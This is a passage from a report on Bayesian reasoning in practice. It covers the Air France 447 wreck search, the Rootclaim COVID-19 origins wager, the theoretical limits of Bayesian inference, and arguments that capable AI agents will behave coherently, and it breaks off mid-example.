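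Their prior combined three scenarios. The first, weighted 35%, spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also weighted 35%, was based on nine earlier crashes in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began, so this scenario put about 96% of its probability inside that distance, compared with 25% for the even spread. The third, weighted 30%, used winds and currents to trace recovered bodies back to where they might have entered the water. It got less weight because the currents were so uncertain.

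The team chose the weights by judgment after talking to the BEA. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have treated the drift of the bodies as evidence and multiplied it into the other two scenarios, instead of averaging it in as a third scenario.

The team represented the prior with 75,000 points, each a possible location. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Points outside the searched area kept their full value before rescaling, so their probability rose afterward.

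The calculation required a detection rate for each search. The team assumed 90% for the sonar, which they considered cautious because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums. They gave the acoustic sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. Because one impact could destroy both beacons, they settled on an overall detection rate of 77% for the beacon search.

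A two-area example shows how this works. Suppose the wreck is 60% likely to be in area A and 40% likely to be in area B. Ships listen throughout A and hear nothing, which would happen 23% of the time if the wreck was there and always if it was in B. The probability of A becomes:

0.60 × 0.23 ÷ (0.60 × 0.23 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.26

Sonar then covers B and also finds nothing. The same calculation can track the probability that the beacons survived. The team's figures imply a 16% chance that neither did.

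| | Wreck in A | Wreck in B | Both beacons dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| After hearing nothing in A | 26% | 74% | 30% |
| After the sonar finds nothing in B | 78% | 22% | 58% |

Area A is now the best place to look, although ships have already covered it. The result doesn't depend much on the exact detection rate. If listening worked 90% of the time instead of 77%, A's probability would still be 60%. If the beacons were certainly dead, the silence there would not count against it, and its probability would be 94%.

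The real search went much the same way. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, which restored the probability of areas where the ships had only listened for them. The BEA planned the 2011 search from the first map, which allowed for beacon failure without assuming it. The search started near the center of the circle and found the wreck after one week, on April 3, 2011. The wreck was in a high-probability area of the second map. When the BEA connected a recovered beacon to a full battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the beacons' condition and the wreck's location together, as in the table.

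Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the ships listening for the beacons seem to have passed over the crash site, so anyone who treated that area as fully searched would have missed the wreck.

Stone and colleagues say that the failure to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. That year's search was guided by a rectangle north and west of the plane's last known position. A group of oceanographers had calculated the rectangle from the drift of bodies and debris and described it as a 95% confidence zone, but that figure was too high. Even without Bayes' theorem, a searcher who knew about the nine earlier crashes and distrusted the beacons would probably have started near the center too. Routine use is better evidence for the method than one success. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H.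 Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the US Coast Guard plans searches for missing people and boats with a Bayesian program every day.

### A wager on the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to settle public controversies by Bayesian calculation. One was whether the virus behind COVID-19 reached people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) starts with a 78% probability of ordinary animal transmission and 0.7% for the accidental release of an engineered virus, and ends with 89% for the accidental release.

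Three pieces of evidence moved Rootclaim's odds the most. The outbreak began in Wuhan, home of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major coronavirus laboratory. Rootclaim counted this as 20 to 1 for a leak over animal transmission. The virus also appeared to combine parts of two others (8 to 1), and it had a furin cleavage site, a short sequence that helps it enter human cells and that its close relatives lack (another 8 to 1). Together these multiply the odds by 1,280. Some other inputs look odd. Rootclaim gave the deliberate release of a bioweapon a prior of 16%, while stating that no such release was known in modern history.

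Rootclaim offered to bet $100,000 on the conclusion, with each side placing its stake in escrow. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student for whom this was a large part of his savings, accepted. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate. The sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work.

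The three video sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the second session. Both judges decided for Miller and an animal origin.

Alexander afterwards put everyone's figures into a common format. The final odds include other factors besides those listed here, and the format splits up some of Stansifer's estimates in ways he hadn't:

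| | Wilf | Van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known cases at a market selling wildlife | 2 to 1 for animal origin | 1,000 to 1 for animal origin | 2,000 to 1 for animal origin | 4,000 to 1 for animal origin |
| Furin site arose by an insertion | 20 to 1 for a leak | 25 to 1 for a leak | 20 to 1 for a leak | 5 to 1 for a leak |
| Chance the laboratory had a suitable parent virus | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
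| Chance it was doing this kind of experiment | 40% | 50% | 6% | 40% |
| Final odds | 533 to 1 for a leak | 285 to 1 for animal origin | 1,300 to 1 for animal origin | About 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for animal origin |

Wilf's and van Treuren's final odds differed by a factor of about 150,000. The market evidence accounts for a factor of 500. Another factor of 500 comes from whether the laboratory had a suitable parent virus and the genetic tools to work with it, and the remaining differences nearly cancel out. Wilf's and Stansifer's odds differed by a factor of about 700,000, of which the market evidence accounts for a factor of 1,000. Wilf and the judges hardly differed on the insertion in the furin site, perhaps the most famous clue in favor of a leak.

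Alexander's own estimate depended heavily on the first cases at the market, which he counted as 500 to 1 in favor of an animal origin. His overall odds were 17 to 1 for that origin. Replacing the 500 to 1 with Wilf's 2 to 1 gives odds of about 15 to 1 for a leak, or a probability of 94%.

### Where the market ratio came from

Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about 1 in 10,000 residents worked at the Huanan Seafood Market. He also cited a ranking of places by phone check-ins that put the market about 1,600th. Wilf pointed to later outbreaks that began when China otherwise had almost no cases. About half started at markets, so he thought clusters must be unusually likely to start there. Miller answered that infected frozen fish had brought the virus to those markets.

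The dispute is about the reference class. A market can be described as one workplace among thousands, a busy indoor place, or the kind of place where COVID-19 outbreaks tend to appear. All three descriptions are true, but the probability of a first cluster there ranges from 1 in 10,000 to well over 1 in 100 depending on which one the analyst chooses.

The other half of the ratio is the chance that an outbreak of animal origin would first appear at this market. Miller put it at 40%, because 7 of the 17 Wuhan shops known to sell wildlife were there. Dividing that by his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a leak gives his ratio of 4,000 to 1. Wilf put the chance for an animal origin below 3%, because the first SARS virus had spread to people mostly through restaurants and other food handlers. Replacing Miller's 40% with 3% would lower the ratio to 300 to 1. If a leak also had a 1% chance of first appearing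 at the market, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1.

Wilf accused his critics of forgetting this division and quoting the 1 in 10,000 as the whole ratio. He may be right about some of the discussion, but the figures in the table already include the division.

Dependence between items of evidence caused problems on both sides. Washburne, in *Reverse Genetic Systems*, points out that tables of this kind rest on the assumption that the items are independent. Miller gave a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose the virus's odd furin sequence and a 1 in 20 chance that they would put an extra amino acid in front of it, for a combined chance of 1 in 200. But a laboratory testing unusual sequences might well do both. If a laboratory that made the first choice would make the second half the time, the combined chance would be 1 in 20. Miller multiplied about twenty such stages, though Astral Codex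 Ten suspects that he was partly mocking Wilf.

When a reader asked about dependence between pieces of evidence, Rootclaim replied that it groups related information. But it counted the institute's apparent attempts to distance itself from the outbreak (2 to 1 for a leak over animal transmission) separately from the Chinese government's secrecy (1.5 to 1). Officials who hide anything embarrassing would probably do both, whatever the virus's origin.

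### Rootclaim's reply

Wilf thought the way the two sides stated their numbers had misled the judges. He held that an argument rarely deserves odds like 10,000 to 1, because the chance that the argument is wrong is usually greater than 1 in 10,000. For example, a one-in-a-billion DNA match doesn't make a suspect's guilt a billion times more likely, since laboratories make mistakes. He said he could have argued that the furin site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he claimed only 20 to 1.

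Wilf (2024) complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they ended up with something like an average, which favored whichever side had given the more extreme figures.

The arithmetic of this complaint is sound. Taken at face value, the odds of a million to one for a leak and 10,000 to 1 for an animal origin favor a leak by 100 to 1. Capping both at 20 to 1 makes them cancel, while capping only the first favors an animal origin by 500 to 1. A discount for possible error has to apply to both sides, but nobody has a rule for its size. Alexander accepted the principle and showed how it can go wrong. Someone who allows a 1% chance for each of 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise will give tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 37%.

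Wilf's own figures depended heavily on the discount for human error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, he mentioned during the debate that the odds without it were 700 million to 1 in favor of a leak. His later published conclusion was 94%, or about 16 to 1.

The complaint is less convincing as an explanation of the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation, and said he wasn't convinced that the method was appropriate. Van Treuren worked through the case both intuitively and numerically, and was relieved that the answers agreed. Neither seems to have changed his mind because of the theorem. Both were numerate and well informed, and had weeks of material, so a lack of skill or support can't be the main reason the theorem helped them so little.

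Six people, including the viewers Alexander and Daniel Filan, produced estimates that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without the two debaters, the estimates ranged between 17 to 1 and 1,300 to 1 in favor of an animal origin. The highest of these is still about 76 times the lowest, a difference large enough to turn a 90% probability into about 10%.

Alexander concluded that the method doesn't work on problems like this, but gave it some credit for showing exactly where people disagree. People who only say they are sure may disagree just as much without anyone noticing. Fisk saw the same benefit in the CIA's 1969 trial. It was considerable here, because a reader of the table can ignore most of the genetics and concentrate on the market and the laboratory's collection of viruses.

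The disagreement continues even though its source is known. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, argues that the virus first infected people earlier and somewhere else. Weissman had earlier reasoned that if the outbreak began at the market, patients with no known link to it should live farther away than those with one, because the virus needed extra steps to reach them. But they lived closer, which suggested that doctors had looked for cases mainly near the market.

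Alexander replied that vendors could have infected people at nearby restaurants, while shoppers came from across the city. He also said that officials didn't make a market link part of the diagnosis until January 3, 2020, and that 10 of the 19 earliest cases at one group of hospitals already had such a link. Both men are arguing about how likely the map of cases would be under a given explanation, a probability that no formula can supply.

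The official position is also unsettled. Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes the World Health Organization's scientific advisory group as concluding in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggests an animal origin. As of June 2026, Lenz describes the question as unresolved. Some intelligence services consider a laboratory incident plausible, but with only low or moderate confidence and no direct proof.

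### Why the search succeeded

Many of the inputs to the Air France map were as subjective as anything in the debate. For example, the team couldn't understand why aircraft had taken almost six days to spot any debris, so they assumed a 70% chance that this part of the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. But the map only had to show where to look next, whereas the odds calculated in the debate were the final product. If the map was wrong, the next search would fail and the team would use that result to correct it, having lost some ship time.

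The searchers also had a complete set of possible answers, because the wreck had to be somewhere inside the circle and could be in only one place. The possible origins of a virus have no such boundary. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins* (2025) discusses a paper by the economist Andrew Levin, which compared an accidental leak of a "chimera" virus with the transmission of a natural virus from a wild mammal. Neither hypothesis covers a researcher who caught a natural virus while collecting samples. Rootclaim did list that possibility separately, but most of the argument in the debate was about an engineered virus.

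Detection rates make an even bigger difference. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Wilf counted this as 4 to 1 against an animal origin, while both judges gave it no weight. As with the failed search for the beacons, its weight should depend on how likely the search was to succeed. The authorities had the market's animals killed, and nobody tested its raccoon dogs, the animals considered most likely to have carried the virus. Their detection rate was therefore zero, and the failure to find an infected one is almost no evidence that they were uninfected. The Air France team could estimate such rates from equipment tests and past crashes, but investigators in Wuhan would need to know what Chinese officials had looked for and what they had withheld.

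Everyone in the search wanted to find the same wreck, and nobody gained by inflating the probability of one area. Wilf and Miller, by contrast, each had $100,000 and a public reputation at stake. Those stakes gave them a strong reason to check each other's claims. Miller showed that one supposedly early patient, a Mr. Chen, had apparently gone to the hospital on December 8 with dental problems and caught the virus there later. But the stakes also gave each man a reason to choose figures that helped his case, and two judges are a less reliable check on bad figures than sonar images are.

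Since no physical check was available, Alexander suggested testing the method itself. Wilf would train five people to his standard, and they would independently analyze the same difficult questions. If their answers differed by a factor of 1,000, that would suggest the method depended too much on who was using it. Close agreement would be encouraging, although five people with the same teacher could share the same mistakes. Rootclaim doubted that such a test would persuade a wide audience, but said it had no better idea.

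## Theoretical limits of Bayesian calculation

High stakes and missing records caused some of the difficulties in the COVID-19 debate, but impartial people with good data would still have faced others. Statisticians and computer scientists have shown that Bayesian updating can require an enormous number of probabilities or an impractical amount of computing, and that it can lead to near-certainty about a false hypothesis. Bayesians have replies to all of these results, and some are good.

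### How dependence multiplies

Suppose ten reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of an invasion. If they are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is 3^10, or 59,049. If all ten repeat one source, the combined ratio is 3. With a 1% prior, the probability of invasion is 99.8% if the reports are independent and 3% if they repeat one source.

Most real files lie in between. If the first report multiplies the odds by 3 and each later one by 1.5, the probability comes to 54%. With 1.3 instead of 1.5, it comes to 24%, and few analysts could explain why they had chosen one figure over the other.

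The number of probabilities needed to describe every possible pattern of dependence grows rapidly with the number of items of evidence. Two yes-or-no items can turn out in four ways, and three probabilities are enough to describe them because the four must total 100%. Twenty items can turn out in 1,048,576 ways, so an analyst who allows any kind of dependence needs 1,048,575 probabilities for each hypothesis. If the items are independent under each hypothesis, 20 are enough.

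An analyst who already has the evidence can also use just 20 probabilities, one for each item given the items before it, because only one of the million possible combinations occurred. But the last probability depends on the other 19 items, and Befani found such judgments mostly impractical.

The best Bayesian reply is that pieces of evidence rarely depend on one another in unrestricted ways. Suppose the twenty reports come from four sources, and what each source reports depends only on whether he believes an invasion is coming. For each hypothesis, the analyst needs four probabilities, one for each source holding that belief. He also needs two probabilities for each report, one if its source holds the belief and one if he doesn't. These 40 probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so two hypotheses require 48 numbers instead of more than two million. Shimony (1994), in *Finding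 MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, notes that in many interesting cases the number of probabilities in a Bayesian network grows in proportion to the number of variables, not exponentially.

This reply works if the analyst knows what causes what. Every arrow missing from the network is an assumption that one thing doesn't directly influence another. If the analyst doesn't know that the four sources all attend the same weekly briefing, the network may count one rumor four times. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for each source, the combined ratio would be 81 when it should be 3. The teams that did well with BARD worked from texts that supplied the probabilities, so they had little need to find such connections themselves.

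### How hard the computation is

Even with a correct network, the computation may take too long. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Computer scientists therefore generally believe that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm that did so could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems in polynomial time.

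The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Course notes from the University of Illinois use this one:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

The puzzle is whether any combination of true and false values for W, X, Y and Z makes the whole expression true. The network has a box for each letter, with a 50% chance of being true, and a box for each bracket. The bracket boxes connect to a final box that is true only if all the brackets are. Of the 16 combinations, 11 make the expression true, so the final box has an 11/16 (69%) probability of being true. If the puzzle had no solution, the probability would be zero. Anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, including one with 100 letters and about 10³⁰ combinations.

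Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this applies both to getting within a set number of percentage points of the true probability and to getting within a set ratio of it. Random sampling can't guarantee a good approximation in a reasonable time either, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong.

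In a simple form of sampling, a computer simulates the network many times, keeps the runs that match the evidence, and counts how many of those include an invasion. If each of 40 independent items of evidence appears in half the runs, only about one run in a trillion will match them all. Better methods discard fewer runs, but none is fast for every network if Dagum and Luby's assumption holds.

These results matter to psychologists who think the mind works by approximating Bayesian inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, conclude that approximation alone doesn't make the problem manageable. Their example is finding the most probable combination of explanations for a set of observations, which is NP-hard even if a combination with close to the highest probability will do. Approximation programs often run fast,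 but only on some kinds of problem, which Kwisthout and colleagues want researchers to identify. If a Bayesian network is close enough to a tree, for example, a computer can find even the exact answer quickly.

Bayesians reply that worst cases need not be typical. Huggins describes a later result, published by Dagum and Luby in 1997, in which a sampling method approximates the answer quickly as long as the network contains no extreme probabilities. The logic puzzle requires boxes that are certain to be true or false once their inputs are known, and evidence about human affairs is seldom that certain. For example, a troop movement might have a 90% chance of appearing before an invasion and a 5% chance otherwise, and nobody can build the puzzle out of boxes like that.

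Computing time explains almost none of the low use of formal updating in the cases this report covers. The CIA's Middle East series had four hypotheses, so updating on twenty independent items would have required 80 multiplications. The Air France team updated 75,000 points without difficulty.

The computational difficulty of Bayesian inference is more of a problem for the claim that good practitioners approximate Bayes' theorem informally. Nobody can do this for every possible Bayesian network, so if the claim is right, the problems practitioners face must have some feature that makes approximation feasible. Forecasting tournament questions may have one, since a forecaster can often start from a base rate and adjust for a few pieces of news.

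### The hypothesis nobody listed

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 100% only if someone has listed every possible hypothesis, which nobody can ever do. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, answered that the list can always end with "something else", but admitted that the probability of the evidence given "something else" was likely to be particularly vague. Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces the exchange.

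The vagueness of a catch-all hypothesis can greatly affect the answer. Suppose hypotheses A and B each have a 45% prior and the catch-all has 10%. The evidence had a 2% chance of appearing under A and a 1% chance under B. If it had a 0.1% chance under the catch-all, the probability of A rises to 66%. If that chance was 50% instead, the probability of A falls to 14% and the catch-all gets 79%. Nobody can say which figure is right, because the catch-all doesn't describe anything in particular. The only result that holds either way is that A is twice as probable as B.

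Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the discussion, thought Barnard's point was a distraction. He argued that posterior probabilities apply to the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a new one, a Bayesian will add it. Lindley called this "extending the conversation", according to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025). Barnard replied that a probability of one third among one set of hypotheses can't be compared with one third among another set. Egon Pearson, also a statistician, suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

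Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give an example in which forgetting would be harmful. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. That result is 3.2 million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, so if she started at even odds, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

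She was nearly certain about the kitchen until she thought of another explanation, that the strips were contaminated. If she would have given that explanation a 1% prior before the test, its probability is now 98%. With a prior of 0.1%, it would be 86%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a rule for such cases. The new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, which has no definite probability, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. The inspector still thinks a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, but both have become improbable. The rule is sensible, but she must still choose a prior for the new hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that under this rule Bayesians lose the usual guarantee of eventually settling on the truth, and proposes a version that partly restores it.

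A more ambitious reply is to begin with a set that already contains every reasonable hypothesis. In theory, this solves the problem, because no new hypothesis can come from outside the set. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives each hypothesis a prior of 2 to the power of −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. However, no program can compute *K* for every hypothesis, so an analyst can't calculate these priors.

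The physics paper *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) introduces a separate unknown alternative for each piece of evidence that the favored theories can explain. An intelligence analyst could likewise ask whether an unlisted explanation might account for each report. That is easier than judging how probable the whole file would be if some unlisted explanation were true, though the answer is still a guess.

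### Small worlds and wrong models

Savage knew that his theory could not cover everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, which his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). The first, "Look before you leap," means considering every possibility in advance and making one plan to cover them all. The second is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In a large world, nobody can foresee all the possibilities or work out their consequences, so looking before every leap is impossible.

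Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, therefore recommends choosing a world small enough to apply "look before you leap", such as the circle around Air France 447's last reported position. He could not give criteria for choosing one and thought the choice might always depend on judgment and experience. He added that everyone has had practice at choosing and that people largely agree in their choices. But agreement does not guarantee a good choice. In 1973, CIA analysts agreed on a small world in which Egypt could not attack until it had rebuilt its air force.

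If the small world leaves out the truth, more evidence may not help. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the standard result for a finite list of hypotheses. As evidence accumulates, the posterior probability concentrates on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth, even if they are all false. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a more general version in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*.

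"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over all possible observations using their true probabilities. It is large when the hypothesis gives a very low probability to things that happen fairly often.

Suppose an agency considers only two possibilities about an informant: he is right 90% of the time, or he is guessing and is right 50% of the time. It starts at even odds and checks 100 of his reports. If 75 are correct, the odds become 47 to 1 that he is 90% accurate. If 70 are correct, they become more than 1,200 to 1 that he is guessing. Anyone looking at the raw counts would say that he is right about 75% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, but the agency did not include either figure among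 the possibilities it considered.

The same thing can happen with an invasion warning. If the analyst lists only "invasion" and "routine exercise", but the government is bluffing, its threats and alerts will fit "invasion" better than "routine exercise". The more carefully it bluffs, the closer the analyst's probability of war gets to 100%.

The agency's choice of what to observe can also affect which hypothesis it settles on. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to learners whose actions affect their data. For these learners, the closest hypothesis depends on how often they take each action. An agency that mostly photographs ports may settle on whichever hypothesis best fits the ports and miss what is happening inland.

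Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian statistician, uses Bayes' theorem for only part of an analysis. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) assume that every model in social science is false. They use Bayesian updating to estimate quantities within a model, then check whether data simulated from the model resemble the real data. If not, they change the model. Comparing the posterior probabilities of several models can't replace this check, because one of them will have the highest probability even if all of them fit badly.

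Their example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They then found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They needed Bayesian methods to get usable estimates for states with few respondents, but they never calculated the probability that a model was true.

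The food inspector could have used a similar check. Five positive tests out of five would happen only once in 3,125 visits to a careless kitchen. Her posterior probability showed that a careless kitchen was a much better explanation than a careful one, but the check would have shown that it was still a bad explanation. Because almost any detailed set of evidence is improbable under every hypothesis, she would have to check a simple feature, such as the number of positive tests, and preferably one she chose before seeing the results.

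Gelman writes in a blog post that he sees no use in saying that Newton's laws were 99% likely to be true in 1850 and 50% likely in 1900. One commenter agreed about models that nobody believes, but hoped he would still estimate probabilities for claims that could be true. The prediction that an invasion will happen is such a claim, and the policymaker wants to know how likely it is. Gelman also conceded in the comments that if he rejects all the models, he can't fully accept the conclusions he draws within them, and said he had no great answer to that. His practice gives analysts a way to notice that their list of hypotheses is wrong, but they must still think of the right one themselves.

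### Evidence that somebody chose to release

A likelihood also depends on how the evidence reached the analyst. Suppose a ministry has ten inspection reports on a chemical plant. Each report has an 80% chance of being favorable if the plant is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't, independently of the others. A journalist obtains one report, and it is favorable. The table shows what this is worth, starting from a 50% probability that the plant is safe:

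| How the report came out | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the plant is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone picked it at random | 2 to 1 for safe | 67% |
| The ministry released its most favorable report | 1.006 to 1 for safe | 50% |
| A critic of the plant released the least favorable report | 1,024 to 1 for safe | 99.9% |
| The ministry released all its favorable reports, and this was the only one | About 9,800 to 1 for unsafe | 0.01% |

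The report is authentic and accurate in every row. If the ministry picks the best of ten reports, it can almost always find a favorable one, even for an unsafe plant. If a critic picks the worst and it is favorable, all ten must be favorable. In the last row, the journalist can infer that the other nine were unfavorable. None of this would show in the letter and number grades that NATO services give to reports, because the ministry could be completely reliable and the report entirely true.

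Bayesians can reply that this is an argument for the theorem, since the table consists of ordinary Bayesian calculations. The user has to include the method of selection in the likelihood and, if the method is uncertain, treat each possible method as part of the hypothesis. Game theorists do this when they analyze a sender who chooses what to disclose and a receiver who knows the sender's motives.

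The reply is correct, but it requires knowing how many reports exist, who chose this one and what that person wanted, and a journalist seldom has that information. Giving the four rows equal probability wouldn't be neutral, because they have opposite implications.

Deception makes evidence harder to interpret, because the other side can respond to the analyst's methods. Suppose a troop movement has an 80% chance of appearing before an invasion and a 40% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 2. If there is a 50% chance that the government will stage a movement for foreign satellites whatever its plans, the chances rise to 90% and 70%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If the government learns which signs the analyst relies on, it can stage those, and it may also guess that the analyst expects this. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, because nobody was trying to fool this analyst when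 they were recorded.

Reporters deal with a simpler version of the problem by asking why a source is talking to them. The answer can help them work out which row of the table applies, though it doesn't give them a likelihood ratio. Identifying the right row matters far more here than calculating the ratio precisely.

### When the calculation is not worth the time

Critics often object that Bayesian standards are too demanding for people. A perfect Bayesian has exact, mutually consistent probabilities and is certain of every logical truth. Savage observed that a person who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Logical induction, a more recent theory, drops the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual Bayesian defense that an ideal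 can be worth striving for even if nobody can attain it.

More work on a problem takes time that the analyst could spend on something else. Bayesian decision theory itself provides a way to compare these options. The extra work is worth doing if it might change the decision and the expected improvement is greater than the value of using the time elsewhere.

The editor in the earlier example will publish an accusation only if it is at least 95% likely to be true. The reporter's informal estimate is 80%. A day spent working out likelihoods and overlaps might change this to anything from 70% to 88%, but the editor wouldn't publish at any figure in that range. The calculation can't affect the decision, so on this theory it is worth nothing here.

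The reporter could instead spend the day finding a witness, who would confirm a true story 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Confirmation would raise the probability from 80% to 97%, and even from 70% it would rise just above 95%. Counting a true story as 1 and a false one as −19, as the 95% threshold implies, the expected gain from finding the witness is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 × 19 = 0.34

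The day is therefore worth about a third as much as a true story. By Bayesian standards, the reporter should look for the witness and leave the estimate rough.

Refining the calculation is a better use of time when the estimate is close to the threshold and new facts are hard to get. If the reporter's estimate is between 90% and 98% and nobody else will talk, working out whether two documents share an author might settle the matter. Expensive decisions can also justify the effort. The Air France team had no witness to question, and a few weeks of analysis cost little compared with another season of searching the wrong part of the ocean. The cost per case also falls when the same problem recurs, as in DNA laboratories.

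Informal judgment is better when every plausible estimate leads to the same decision, or when an easily obtained new fact would help more than further analysis of the old ones. It may also be better when the inputs are so uncertain that the calculated range is no narrower than the original guess. Many of the problems reporters and analysts face every day probably meet one of these conditions, although nobody seems to have measured how many.

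People can also use the claim that a calculation wouldn't change the decision as an excuse to skip it. To know that it wouldn't, they need at least a rough idea of the result, and someone who is already confident will tend to assume that the calculation would show nothing new. Savage wanted to use his theory mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and a quick calculation with the two or three strongest pieces of evidence is often enough for that.

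## Whether capable agents will be Bayesian

Savage wanted to use his theory mainly to check his own decisions, but some AI researchers use theories like his to predict how powerful machines will behave. They argue that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will keep losing things it values, that enough training or self-improvement will remove those losses, and that the resulting agent will act on probabilities it updates by Bayes' theorem.

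### The argument from avoidable losses

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability) and as if it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, he argued, others can exploit it so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His simplest example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore waste time and energy traveling in circles.

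Business competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that others already exploit. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own program would look for all its possible weaknesses, as long as the search didn't use too many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a more careful version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. It is enough for the programmers, the training or the machine itself to detect particular losses, such as the fares for a circular trip, and remove the behavior that causes them, even if the machine doesn't care about being rational. Perfect consistency would take too much computing, so Yudkowsky predicts only that people won't be able to identify in advance any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. He reasons that the agent could also find any serious mistake that a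 person could easily find.

This is a prediction about how the agent looks from outside. Yudkowsky is fairly sure that an advanced agent can't literally use probability theory and will need some substitute that needs less computation. He also lists ways the prediction could fail. Some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm. Somebody might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and then prevent it from modifying itself. There may also be a better way of reasoning that nobody has discovered. The prediction assumes that the agent has gone through strong, general optimization, and he has put the chance of that at 75% for an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival.

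### Betting against a bad update

The best-known support for the claim is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, assumes that people's degrees of belief determine which bets they find acceptable. Someone who is 20% sure of an invasion, for instance, should consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. If her degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at prices she considers fair so that she is certain to lose. The conclusion is that her degrees of belief ought to follow those rules.

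One of those rules connects conditional probabilities with ordinary ones. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a trader buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if they win. He prices them at 60 cents for one event, 70 cents for a second event if the first happens (with a refund if it doesn't), and 20 cents for both together. The last price should be 0.60 × 0.70, or 42 cents. Anyone who sells him ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the last will make at least $1.

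So far, this covers only the prices he sets at one time. To reach Bayesian updating, the bookmaker also has to bet on how people change their minds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a report of troop movements will arrive this week, and a 20% chance of an invasion if it does. But she always overreacts to such reports, and when one arrives she will say 30%. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets, each at a price she considers fair when she accepts it:

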